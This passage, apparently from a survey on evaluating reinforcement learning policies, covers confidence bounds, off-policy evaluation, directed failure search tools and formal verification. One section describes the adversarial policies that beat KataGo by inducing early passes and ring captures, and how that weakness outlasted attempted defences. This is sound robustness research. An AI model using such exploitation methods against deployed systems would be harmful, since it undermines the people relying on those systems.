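After 100 clean episodes, the bound is about 3%. Solving for $n$ gives the number of clean episodes needed to show that the failure rate is at most $p$:

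$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - p)}$$

A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 299 independent episodes if the failure rate is 1% and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. Random testing takes too many episodes when failures are very rare, which is one reason to search for them directly.

Good policies often fail this test. A policy that fails in 0.5% of episodes, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 episodes without a failure. An evaluator may then be tempted to restart the count, but repeated attempts make the test easier to pass. A policy that fails in exactly 1% of episodes passes a single test about 5% of the time, but has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that bounds for a fixed sample size do not hold if evaluators stop whenever the results look good. Sequential tests, such as those in *Beyond Binary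 Success* (2026), let evaluators check the data repeatedly and often need fewer trials.

The formula also assumes independent episodes. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. If an evaluator runs 10 episodes in each of 10 building layouts, and the layout alone determines whether the robot fails, the 100 episodes give only 10 independent results, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 3%.

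### Bounds for failure counts and averages

When a test does find failures, the Clopper–Pearson method extends the same reasoning. Let $x$ be the number of failures in $n$ episodes and $\beta$ the accepted probability of error, 0.05 for a 95% bound. The upper bound is the failure rate at which $x$ or fewer failures would have probability $\beta$:

$$P(X \le x \mid p_U) = \beta, \qquad P(X = k \mid p) = \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}\; p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

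Here $X$ is the number of failures in a test of $n$ episodes. The first probability is the sum of the second over $k = 0, 1, \dots, x$, with $p$ equal to $p_U$.

For 100 episodes, the upper bound on the failure rate is 4.7% after one failure and 7.6% after three. An evaluator who plans to allow one failure needs 473 episodes to show a failure rate of at most 1%, compared with 299 when no failures are allowed.

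A two-sided interval also has a lower limit, so it allows an error of only $\beta/2$ at each end. Zero failures in 100 episodes then give an upper limit of 3.6%. Evaluators should state whether their interval is one-sided or two-sided, since a safety claim usually needs only the upper limit.

Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, calculated that exact Clopper–Pearson intervals are wider than good approximate intervals by about $1/n$, or one percentage point for 100 episodes. This is a small drawback for a safety claim, since the exact intervals contain the true rate at least as often as their nominal confidence level. The textbook approximation, the Wald interval, works badly here because its width is zero after a test without failures, which wrongly implies certainty that the policy never fails. *CORE-RL* (2026) rejects the Wald interval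 for similar reasons and uses Clopper–Pearson to bound the failure rate of policies under noise.

Thulin also gives a formula for the number of episodes a test needs. If the evaluator expects a failure rate of 5% and wants a 95% interval 5 percentage points wide, the test needs about 330 episodes.

For averages of returns or costs, Hoeffding's inequality plays a similar role. If the cost of an episode always lies between 0 and $b$, the true average is, with probability at least $1 - \beta$, no higher than

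$$\bar{C} + b\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2n}}$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the average over $n$ independent episodes. This holds for any distribution of costs in that range, but the bound can be too loose to use. In Safety Gym, an episode of 1,000 steps can have any cost from 0 to 1,000. With 100 episodes, the second term is 122, so a measured average of 20 cannot show that the policy meets a budget of 25. Reducing the term to 5 would take about 60,000 episodes.

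The usual normal approximation gives a much tighter bound. If the sample's standard deviation is 30, it adds only 4.9 to the measured average after 100 episodes. But it estimates how much costs vary from the sample alone. A policy with a cost of 100 in 5% of episodes and 0 in the rest has a 36% chance of showing no cost in 20 episodes, and the approximation would then give an upper bound of zero. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this mistake because it always allows for high-cost episodes that the test missed.

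### Many test conditions

If an evaluator tests a policy under 20 perturbations and calculates a 95% bound for each, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can reach 64% when the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error probability $\beta$ equally among the $m$ bounds, so each has an error probability of at most $\beta/m$. The chance that at least one bound is wrong is no more than the sum of these probabilities, so it is at most $\beta$ even if the tests are dependent.

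Correcting for 20 conditions raises the number of failure-free episodes needed to show a failure rate of at most 1% from 299 to 597 per condition. With the 220 perturbations of Chen and colleagues, it would be 835 per condition, or 183,700 in total. That total is large mostly because there are so many conditions, and relatively little because of the correction.

*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) combines Clopper–Pearson bounds in this way to compare many policies with a reference policy. A policy passes if the lower bound on the difference shows that its success rate is at most five percentage points below the reference policy's.

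The correction is unnecessary if the evaluator approves a policy only when it passes in every condition. To approve an unsafe policy, the evaluator would have to pass it in a condition where it is unsafe, and each uncorrected test limits the probability of that error to 5%. The correction matters when the evaluator makes a separate claim about each condition, for example that a robot is safe on wet floors and with heavy loads but not in poor light.

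### Small groups

A fairness estimate compares groups, and its uncertainty depends mainly on the smallest one. If $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are the standard deviations of return in two groups with $n_i$ and $n_j$ independent episodes, the 95% interval for the difference in average return is approximately

$$(\bar{R}_i - \bar{R}_j) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_i^2}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma_j^2}{n_j}}$$

With 900 episodes for one group, 100 for the other, and a standard deviation of 10 in both, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the group means is about 2.1. The smaller group contributes 90% of the variance, so even unlimited data on the larger group would reduce the margin only to 1.96. Dividing the same 1,000 episodes equally would reduce it to 1.2. An evaluator can choose this division in a simulator, but not when using existing records of real people.

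The problem is worse for measures that use only part of a group, such as equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates among qualified people. If 30 of the 100 people in the smaller group are qualified and the policy accepts half of them, the acceptance rate for those 30 has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

Comparing many small groups also exaggerates inequality. Suppose a policy brings the same average return to 20 groups, and the evaluator has 100 episodes for each, again with a standard deviation of 10. The highest and lowest measured averages can still be expected to differ by about 3.7. Conversely, a small measured gap is weak evidence of fairness. A measured difference of 0.5 with a margin of 2.1 is compatible with both equal treatment and a true difference of 2.6. To claim that a policy is fair, the evaluator has to show that the whole interval lies within the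 permitted gap.

### Comparing algorithms over a few runs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ between two algorithms, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly

$$M \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{\Delta^2}$$

training runs of each. If $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is 5 percentage points, this means 16 runs for a difference of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning for language models, gives the same three numbers from measured variation between runs. It also warns against using fluctuations within one run, or the noise of one evaluation, in place of $\sigma_{\text{run}}$.

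Comparing two trained policies also takes many trials. Distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 356 trials per policy, according to *Physical AI*. Many robot experiments use far fewer. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a difference of 18 points after 20 trials per policy still leaves more than a one-in-ten chance that the apparently worse policy is better.

With very few runs, even the estimate of uncertainty is unreliable. Tomilin and colleagues ran 20 seeds in each of their eight environments to see how the 95% interval changes with the number of runs. Its half-width averaged about 90% of the mean score at two runs, 40% at three and 22% at five. But in two tasks the interval was narrower at three runs than at 20, because the first three runs happened to score similarly.

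In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied the same problem on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each game, then drew small samples from these runs to imitate ordinary papers, most of which used three or five runs. The median score across games varied so much that a stable estimate needed 50 to 100 runs. The published ranking of two of the algorithms, OTR and DER, may have been reversed.

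They recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of all scores and averages the rest. A few extreme games affect it less than they affect the mean, and it needs fewer runs than the median. For its uncertainty, they recommend a stratified bootstrap:

1. For each task, draw as many runs as there are in the data, allowing the same run to appear more than once.
2. Calculate the interquartile mean of all the drawn scores.
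3. Repeat this many thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The intervals worked well with 10 runs per task but were too narrow with three. A bootstrap only resamples the observed scores, so it cannot account for a kind of failure that none of the runs showed. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also recommends the bootstrap as a default, but suggests checking whether the data justify an interval based on Student's t-distribution, which can be tighter.

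The interquartile mean is a poor choice for evaluating safety. If 8 of 10 training runs end with a score of 100 and 2 with a score of 0, the interquartile mean is 100. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend performance profiles, which plot the share of runs above each score and would show the two failed runs.

### Reliability as a separate measurement

Confidence intervals for an average narrow as data accumulate, but the results themselves still vary, and a user may care about that variation directly. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposes measures of it. Dispersion is the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the results. Risk is the average of the worst results, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the lower tail.

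| Where results vary | Dispersion | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Over time in one training run | Interquartile range of the changes in performance within a sliding window | Average of the worst sudden drops, and of the worst falls below an earlier peak |
| Across training runs | Interquartile range of the runs' performance | Average final performance of the worst runs |
| Across test episodes of a fixed policy | Interquartile range of the returns | Average return of the worst episodes |

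Chan and colleagues applied these measures to five algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 training runs per task. SAC and TD3 had about the same median performance, the best of the five, but SAC was more reliable on every measure during training. After training, both were among the less reliable algorithms from one test episode to the next. On 60 Atari games, Rainbow had better median performance than IQN but was less reliable on many of the measures.

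These comparisons use average ranks, so they show which algorithm varied more but not by how much. Low dispersion alone does not mean an agent performs well, since an agent that always fails is also consistent.

### A comparison of reward functions for cyber defense

*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) uses several of these measures to study agents that defend simulated computer networks. The usual reward functions are dense, with penalties for each compromised machine and for costly actions. The paper compares them with sparse rewards, such as +1 whenever no machine is compromised (sparse positive) and −1 only when the attacker has taken the whole network (sparse negative).

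Returns from different reward functions are not comparable, so the researchers scored every agent by the number of compromised machines. They used the highest number reached within each step, because an agent can restore a machine before the step ends, which hides the breach from an ordinary evaluation. They trained 25 policies in each setting and tested each policy for 1,000 episodes.

In Yawning Titan, a simulator with networks of 2 to 50 machines, combining the sparse positive and sparse negative rewards worked best, with an average of 2.0 machines compromised. The average was 2.7 for sparse positive alone, 6.2 and 6.3 for two dense rewards, and 10.3 for sparse negative alone. The rewards ranked in almost the same order in the worst 5% of episodes. The results were less clear in MiniCAGE, which simulates a company network with 13 machines. Its sparse negative reward is −1 when an attack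 affects the main operational server.

| Reward function in MiniCAGE | Average compromised machines | Average in the worst 5% | Dispersion across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.46 |
| Sparse positive and negative | 1.35 | 2.93 | 0.47 |
| Sparse negative | 2.77 | 3.64 | 0.19 |
| Default dense reward | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.31 |

Bates and colleagues conclude that well-chosen sparse rewards produce better policies with lower risk, but the MiniCAGE results only weakly support the claim about average performance and do not support the claim about risk. The sparse positive reward lowered the average by 9% compared with the default reward, and the 95% intervals slightly overlap (1.24–1.34 for sparse positive, 1.31–1.51 for default). Its worst 5% was about 50% worse than the default's. Agents trained with the sparse positive reward also allowed more attacks on the operational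 server (0.28 per episode, compared with 0.03), although attackers gained privileged access to fewer machines overall.

The dispersion figures are harder to interpret. Bates and colleagues standardize the runs' rewards before measuring their spread, to make different reward scales comparable. The notation suggests that they divide by the standard deviation across those same runs, which would also remove most of the difference in spread they are trying to measure.

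Their hardest test shows why a claim about an algorithm needs many runs. In a 50-machine network where attacker and defender act in random order, the 25 policies trained on the sparse positive reward allowed an average of 27 compromised machines, but the best allowed only 0.94. An organization could reasonably install that one policy, but it should first test it on new episodes, because the best result out of 25 is probably partly luck.

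### When nobody can run the policy

A hospital cannot try an untested treatment policy on hundreds of patients to estimate its failure rate. Off-policy evaluation instead uses records of decisions made under another policy, called the behavior policy $\pi_b$. The simplest method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy $\pi$ would have been more likely to produce:

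$$\hat{J}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}$$

Here $R_i$ is the return of recorded episode $i$. Replacing it with the episode's cost gives an estimate of safety. In their review of the field, Uehara, Shi and Kallus (2022), in *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, state three assumptions behind such estimates:

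- Coverage: the behavior policy sometimes took every action that the new policy would take in the same state. Records from a hospital that never gave a certain drug to patients over 80 cannot show what would happen if it did.
- Consistency: the recorded outcome is the one that the recorded action produces, and actions at other times or for other patients do not interfere with it.
- No unmeasured confounding: the records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. A doctor's unrecorded impression that a patient looked frail would violate this.

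Even when all three hold, the weights can become very large. If the behavior policy chose between two actions at random and the new policy always makes one particular choice, only about one recorded episode in a million matches the new policy for 20 steps. That episode gets a weight of about a million and all the others get zero.

*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows how the possibility of very large weighted returns loosens confidence bounds. The paper uses 100,000 recorded episodes of a task in which a car must climb out of a valley, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The estimated return was 0.191, but Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000, because a single weighted return could in theory exceed two billion. The paper's method caps very large weighted returns, which can only lower their expected value, and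 it gave a lower bound of 0.154. A developer can use such a bound to require high confidence that a new policy is no worse than the old one before running it.

Uehara and colleagues describe two alternatives to importance sampling. The direct method fits a model that predicts returns from states and actions. Its estimates vary less than those from importance sampling but are biased if the model is wrong. A doubly robust estimator uses importance sampling to correct the model's errors, and with enough data it is accurate if either the model or the estimated behavior policy is correct. In long episodes, the error of stepwise weighting can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Other estimators avoid this if the process is Markov and its dynamics stay the same over time. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) cautions that agreement between estimators is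 only a diagnostic, because they can share a false assumption.

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used the records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients to evaluate a learned policy for prescribing blood thinners and related drugs. Importance sampling could not give a useful estimate because its effective sample size was 0.21% of the data, or fewer than 100 patients. Fitted Q-evaluation, a direct method, suggested that the policy was better than the doctors' decisions (p = 0.0002). This result would survive a Bonferroni correction for all 14 reward functions in the study, which requires a p-value below 0.0036.

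However, the reward depended on patients' disability after three months, which largely reflects how ill they were on arrival. Rhee used a model to predict each patient's outcome from their initial condition and subtracted that prediction from the reward. The estimated improvement then fell by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.291). The subtraction may also remove part of a real treatment effect, but Rhee estimates that it would remove only about a quarter. Including more patients would have narrowed the original interval but would not have corrected this error.

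*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes sensitivity analysis for unrecorded confounders. The evaluator assumes a limit on how strongly hidden factors could have influenced decisions and outcomes, then calculates the range of returns consistent with that limit. If the range includes returns worse than those of current practice, the hospital needs new data, such as a supervised trial, before it can conclude that the policy is an improvement.

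## Finding rare failures and proving their absence

Random test episodes give good estimates of how often common failures occur but can miss rare ones. If a delivery robot fails once in 100,000 episodes, a test of 1,000 random episodes has only a 1% chance of revealing a failure. A company that runs 1,000 of these robots for 100 episodes each per day should still expect about one failure a day. An evaluator who cannot run millions of episodes can search for situations in which the policy fails, or try to prove that there are none.

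### Searching where failures are likely

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato and colleagues (2018) found that random testing could miss an agent's failures even when it used as much computation as training the agent did. They instead trained a second model to predict failure from the starting conditions, then tested the agent where the predicted risk was highest.

A good agent rarely fails, so it provides few examples for training such a predictor. Uesato and colleagues therefore used the failures of related but weaker agents, which helps only if those agents fail in similar situations. In tests with a simulated humanoid and a simulated car, their method needed 198 times fewer episodes than random testing to find a failure in one task and 3,100 times fewer in the other. Later tools use similar predictors. According to Wang and Xie, a 2024 tool called INDAGO, which learns from the agent's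 failures during training, detects 50% more failures than the best earlier method.

Random episodes estimate how often a policy fails in ordinary use, while directed search tests whether it can fail at all. For a robot whose only danger is bad weather, the failure rate is more useful, because the weather doesn't depend on the robot's weaknesses. Directed search matters more if a thief might look for those weaknesses, since the thief could then trigger a failure that almost never occurs in random episodes.

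### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, which should expose easily exploited weaknesses. The researchers trained opponents solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo. These opponents could make only legal moves, but during training they could query KataGo's network to predict its replies.

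The first opponent was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the scoring rules. Wang and Gleave's team then blocked early passes and trained a second opponent, which learned to capture a large ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo failed to protect.

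Letting KataGo search further ahead did not remove this weakness. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before a move. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, the second opponent won 95.7% of games against the version with blocked passes. It still won 72% against the original version at 10 million visits. Yet both opponents lose to human amateurs. Human experts also learned the ring attack and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several superhuman programs.

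Later attempts at defense had limited success. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began adding hand-written positions from the ring attack to its training. *Positional adversarial training*, a page from the attack project, reports that a new attack beat the strongest network of December 2023 in 91% of games at 512 visits. This attack leads KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason.

A second defense alternated between training a new attacker and retraining KataGo against it. According to *Beyond the Board* (2024), each retrained version resisted all earlier attackers, but a new attacker beat the final version in 42% of games at 65,536 visits. But more search helped against some attacks. *Iterated adversarial training* describes one that won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

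The vulnerable Go programs all used convolutional networks, so researchers also trained one that used a vision transformer instead. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that this program was slower to train and weaker for the same amount of search. *Vision transformer* reports that the original ring attack still worked against it.

An evaluator who tested the retrained versions only against known attacks would have concluded that the problem was solved. Evaluators have to restart the search for attacks after every repair. Even then, the highest win rate any attacker achieves is only a lower bound on the win rate the best possible attacker could achieve.

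### How FairTest searches for unfair episodes

Training a new opponent is expensive, and many agents have no opponent. Search-based testing instead starts from recorded episodes and alters them to produce new failures. Wang and Xie's FairTest does this for teams of agents, looking for episodes that divide the reward unevenly among team members. An episode counts as a failure if its Jain's index, the measure of evenness introduced in the section on fairness, is at or below a chosen threshold. One round of the search works as follows:

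1. Run the trained policy from random starting states to obtain 7,500 candidate episodes, and discard those shorter than five steps.
2. Score the candidates and keep 1,500 promising ones.
3. Rerun these episodes, recording the state of the environment at every step.
4. Create new episodes from them by crossover and mutation.
5. Choose the next generation from the old and new episodes.
6. Add every executed episode at or below the threshold to the list of failures.

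Steps 4 to 6 are repeated for three generations. A full run has three rounds, with a stated budget of 18,000 episodes.

Three fitness functions guide the search, and lower values are better for all of them. The first, $f_1$, is Jain's index of the rewards that the agents received. The second, $f_2$, is the estimated probability that the episode is fair. It comes from a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The third, $f_3$, measures how certain the agents were about their actions:

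$$f_3 = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(t,i) \in D}\;\sum_{k}\left(p_{ik}^{t}\right)^2$$

Here $D$ is the set of decisions in the episode, and $p_{ik}^t$ is the probability of action $k$ for agent $i$ at step $t$, calculated from the agent's value estimates. A decision with two equally likely actions contributes 0.5, while one with probabilities of 99% and 1% contributes 0.98. Low values indicate decisions that a small change could reverse.

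Crossover joins the beginning of one episode to the end of another. FairTest chooses where to cut by rounding each agent's value estimates into intervals and treating two states as equivalent if all the rounded estimates match. The joined episode may still be impossible, so after the search, FairTest runs it before counting it as a failure. Mutation returns the environment to a random step of an episode, changes the agents' positions and velocities, and lets the policy continue from there.

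FairTest uses Pareto ranking on $f_2$ and $f_3$ to decide which candidates to keep. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Lower scores are better, so a candidate with scores of (0.1, 0.2) dominates one with (0.3, 0.4), but neither dominates if the scores are (0.1, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.2). FairTest keeps the candidates that no other candidate dominates, then adds or removes some to reach the required number while keeping the scores varied. A separate procedure uses all three fitness functions to choose the next generation.

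### What FairTest found

Wang and Xie tested teams of three agents in three simulated tasks: covering landmarks, gathering food and chasing prey. In each task they used one team trained with QMIX, which links the agents' learning, and one trained with IQL, in which each agent learns separately. The baselines were random testing and three search tools:

- GMT generates unusual starting states.
- MASTest looks for varied team behavior.
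- STARLA looks for unsafe states.

The table shows the average number of failures over 10 runs.

| Task and training algorithm | Random testing | STARLA | Strongest baseline | FairTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, IQL | 84 | 39 | 546 (GMT) | 1,127 |
| Landmarks, QMIX | 96 | 44 | 736 (GMT) | 1,055 |
| Food, IQL | 4,702 | 2,304 | 6,576 (GMT) | 20,592 |
| Food, QMIX | 4,707 | 1,555 | 6,369 (GMT) | 19,403 |
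| Prey, IQL | 883 | 202 | 883 (random) | 4,523 |
| Prey, QMIX | 433 | 238 | 433 (random) | 1,931 |

FairTest found between 43% and 412% more failures than the strongest baseline, and 221% more on average. Its failures also covered more of the state space on average, although GMT's failures covered more in three of the six settings.

The 221% figure may overstate FairTest's advantage over baselines that kept to the budget of 18,000 episodes. In the food task, FairTest recorded more than 18,000 failures, so it must have exceeded the budget or counted some episodes more than once. The three pools of 7,500 candidates alone add up to 22,500 episodes.

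The same problem affects the explanation of why FairTest works. In the prey task, a version with all three fitness functions but no Pareto ranking found 1,046 failures for IQL and 469 for QMIX, only slightly more than random testing. Adding the ranking roughly quadrupled both numbers. Wang and Xie state that the two versions executed the same number of episodes. But the ranking selects from a large pool of episodes that the policy has already run, so a fair comparison has to count those episodes too.

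Failures were also much rarer in some tasks than in others. The threshold was 0.67 in the food task, which is the value when one agent gets nothing and the other two share equally, and 0.80 in the other tasks. Random testing found failures in about 26% of episodes in the food task but only 0.5% in the landmark task. An evaluator hardly needs a directed search in the food task, but it is more useful in the landmark task, where FairTest found 11 to 13 times as many failures as random testing.

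### STARLA and unsafe states

FairTest takes much of its design from STARLA, which Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) described in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. STARLA searches for episodes that reach an unsafe state, whatever their reward. Its three fitness functions are the episode's return, the predicted probability of a safety violation, and the difference in probability between the agent's first and second choices of action.

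Zolfagharian and colleagues tested STARLA on two simple tasks. In one, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and a violation occurs when the cart moves too far from the center. In the other, a car has to climb out of a valley, and a violation occurs when it crosses the left border. When both methods executed the same number of new episodes, STARLA found 2,367 violations in the first task and random testing found 1,789. In the second task, STARLA found 466 and random testing found 390. But random testing found a violation in about a third of the cart episodes and 13% of the car episodes, so these experiments provide little evidence about how well STARLA finds rare failures.

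Some of STARLA's failures may also depend on false observations. If the agent chooses an unexpected action when STARLA reruns a constructed episode, STARLA replaces the state the agent observes with the one from that episode. Zolfagharian and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because the two states are usually similar and real sensors are imperfect. But a failure that needs this replacement is evidence of poor robustness to sensor errors, and does not prove that the policy is unsafe under nominal conditions.

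In Wang and Xie's experiments, STARLA found fewer unfair episodes than random testing in all six settings. Its fitness functions direct the search toward unsafe states, which may not be the states where rewards are most uneven. A search tool that works well for one kind of failure can therefore be worse than random testing at finding another.

### Why a count of failures is not a probability

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared random testing with five fuzzing methods, which generate large numbers of test inputs, often by altering earlier ones. Each method had 12 hours per task. The table gives some results for a simulated two-legged robot whose policy fails in about 1.6% of random episodes.

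| Method | Episodes | Distinct failures | Failures per 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.8 |
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.3 |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.6 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 1.3 |

All four methods tested the same policy, so the differences in their results come from the methods. QDFuzz found three times as many failures per episode as random testing, but fewer in total because it ran fewer episodes. Random testing ranked second in this task and in a simpler one. In a driving simulator, where no method ran more than about 2,400 episodes, random testing ranked below three of the five fuzzing methods.

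A large failure count can also consist of many versions of the same failure. MDPFuzz found the most failures in the driving simulator, but Kang and colleagues sorted them into only two groups of similar behavior. Random testing produced about six groups, and a method that found fewer failures than MDPFuzz produced ten. Different methods also found failures from almost entirely different starting conditions, so each missed many that the others found.

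The number of failures also depends on how the tester defines a valid test. Kang and colleagues counted a failure only if another, independently trained policy succeeded under the same conditions. This excludes impossible tasks, such as a route with no way through, but also difficult, possible tasks that both policies fail.

Under some conditions, an evaluator can estimate the probability of failure from the results of a directed search by using importance sampling, which off-policy evaluation also uses to reweight recorded episodes. Each failure gets the weight $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability of starting condition $x$ in ordinary use and $q(x)$ is the probability that the search chooses it. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of tests.

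Suppose one trip in 1,000 is icy, and a robot fails on half of the icy trips and on no others. If testers run only icy trips, the robot fails in 50% of tests. Icy trips are 1,000 times as common in these tests as in ordinary use, so weighting each failure by 1/1,000 gives the correct estimate of 0.05%. Uesato and colleagues used such weights to estimate failure probabilities from directed tests.

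The coverage assumption applies here too. If the robot also failed on wet floors and the search never tried them, the estimate would be too low. Evaluators can avoid this by drawing some test episodes at random. A genetic search like FairTest chooses each episode based on the results of earlier ones, and evaluators usually cannot calculate $q(x)$. They can use the failures the search finds to repair the policy, but they need separate random episodes to estimate the failure rate.

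Finding no failures does not prove that an agent is safe either. In a 2024 thesis on STARLA, *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, Zolfagharian acknowledges that no testing method is guaranteed to find every safety violation, and proposes also monitoring agents during use.

### Proving a property of one decision

Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that a policy cannot violate a stated property. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, start with properties of a single decision. Let $f$ be the policy's network, $\mathcal{X}$ a region of possible inputs, and $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of unsafe outputs. The policy violates the property if

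$$\exists\, x \in \mathcal{X} \;\text{ such that }\; f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}$$

Their example is a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. The network scores three actions (moving forward, turning left and turning right), and the robot takes the one with the highest score. The region $\mathcal{X}$ contains every sensor reading that differs from the true one by no more than the expected noise. The property holds if, for every reading in the region, at least one turn scores higher than moving forward.

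Some verifiers search for an input that violates the property, and either return one or prove that none exists. Others calculate bounds on the network's outputs over the whole input region. If the bounds exclude every unsafe output, the property holds. If they include both safe and unsafe outputs, the result can be inconclusive, because the bounds may be wider than the true range of outputs.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a sensor reading $x$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the network gives turning a score of $x$ and moving forward a score of $0.75x$. Turning always wins. But a verifier that bounds the two scores separately finds 0.4 to 0.6 for turning and 0.3 to 0.45 for moving forward. These ranges overlap, so it cannot confirm the property. If it splits the region at 0.5, the ranges no longer overlap in either half:

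| Reading | Score for turning | Score for moving forward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.375 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.375 to 0.45 |

The two checks together therefore prove a property that a single check could not. With many inputs, however, splitting soon requires a lot of computation, since halving the range of each of 20 inputs produces about a million regions. Larger networks are also harder to verify exactly because they contain more nonlinear units. A ReLU, a common type of unit, outputs either zero or its input, so 100 ReLUs whose state is undecided allow up to $2^{100}$ combinations. Verifiers can often rule out most of these, but the problem is NP-hard, and the worst-case running time of exact methods grows exponentially with the number of undecided units.

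### From one decision to a whole episode

A policy can make a safe choice in every state that the evaluator checks and still cause an accident later. The robot might always turn away from an obstacle straight ahead but hit another one while turning. To rule this out, a verifier has to follow the policy and its environment together. It starts with a set $\mathcal{S}_0$ of possible starting states and calculates a set that contains every state reachable in the next step:

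$$\mathcal{S}_{t+1} \supseteq \{\text{all states reachable from } \mathcal{S}_t \text{ in one step under } \pi\}$$

If none of these sets contains an unsafe state up to step $T$, no episode from $\mathcal{S}_0$ can become unsafe within $T$ steps.

Verification gets harder as the number of steps grows because each set carries over the excess width of the one before. If each step made the set 5% too wide, the set would be about 130 times too wide after 100 steps and would probably include unsafe states that the robot can never reach. The verifier can split the sets to keep them narrow, but then it has more sets to track.

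The proof also requires a model of the environment, so it holds only as far as the model is correct. If the model assumes a dry floor, the proof does not cover a wet one. Marzari and colleagues add that policies with memory are harder to verify, because the same observation can lead to different actions depending on what happened before. Verifying transformers, the networks behind most language models, remains an open problem because their actions can depend on histories of varying length and their attention mechanism does not fit the assumptions of many verifiers.

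Engineers can sometimes avoid following the system through every step by using a barrier function, which marks out a set of safe states that the system should never leave. A safety filter changes any action that would take the system outside this set. The proof of safety then depends on the barrier function, which may itself be a neural network that needs verification.

### Sound proofs and probabilistic guarantees

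A verification method is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. The method that bounds outputs without splitting is sound but incomplete, since it can fail to confirm a true property.

Probabilistic methods allow a small risk of error or a small share of unsafe inputs, in exchange for speed. For example, if 3,000 inputs drawn at random from a region all lead to safe actions, an evaluator can be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of the region is unsafe, by the same reasoning as for failure-free episodes. The number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the network. PT-LiRPA, one of the tools in the survey, combines calculated bounds with probabilistic reasoning to put an upper limit on the probability of an unsafe action within a region.

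Some tools are designed to map all the unsafe inputs, so that engineers know where to retrain or restrict the policy. Marzari and colleagues compare several of these on VCAS, an aircraft collision avoidance task. An exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the whole unsafe set. PREMAP found 91% of it in 13 seconds without including any safe inputs. The probabilistic tool ε-ProVe found 90% in 0.65 seconds, with an error of 0.02%. On a simulated moon landing, PREMAP took 85 seconds and found only 75% of the unsafe set.

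Like a count of failures, the size of an unsafe region does not give the probability of failure, because it does not show how often the policy enters the region. A policy might spend half its time in an unsafe region that makes up 0.1% of the input space, or never enter it. An attacker might also steer the policy there, as the Go opponents did. A sound proof of safety rules out such attacks within the region and model it covers, but a guarantee that 99.9% of the region is safe does not.

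### Which criteria these tools cover

Evaluators can use directed search to test safety, robustness and fairness if they can tell from an episode whether it is a failure. STARLA and the fuzzing methods search for unsafe or failed episodes, and an adversary that perturbs observations or actions tests robustness. FairTest covers fairness only in the sense of an even division among artificial agents.

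Verification tools mostly address safety and robustness. A single proof can be evidence of both, such as a proof that the robot never drives toward an obstacle despite sensor noise. Marzari and colleagues' comparison of tools has columns for robustness and safety but none for fairness.

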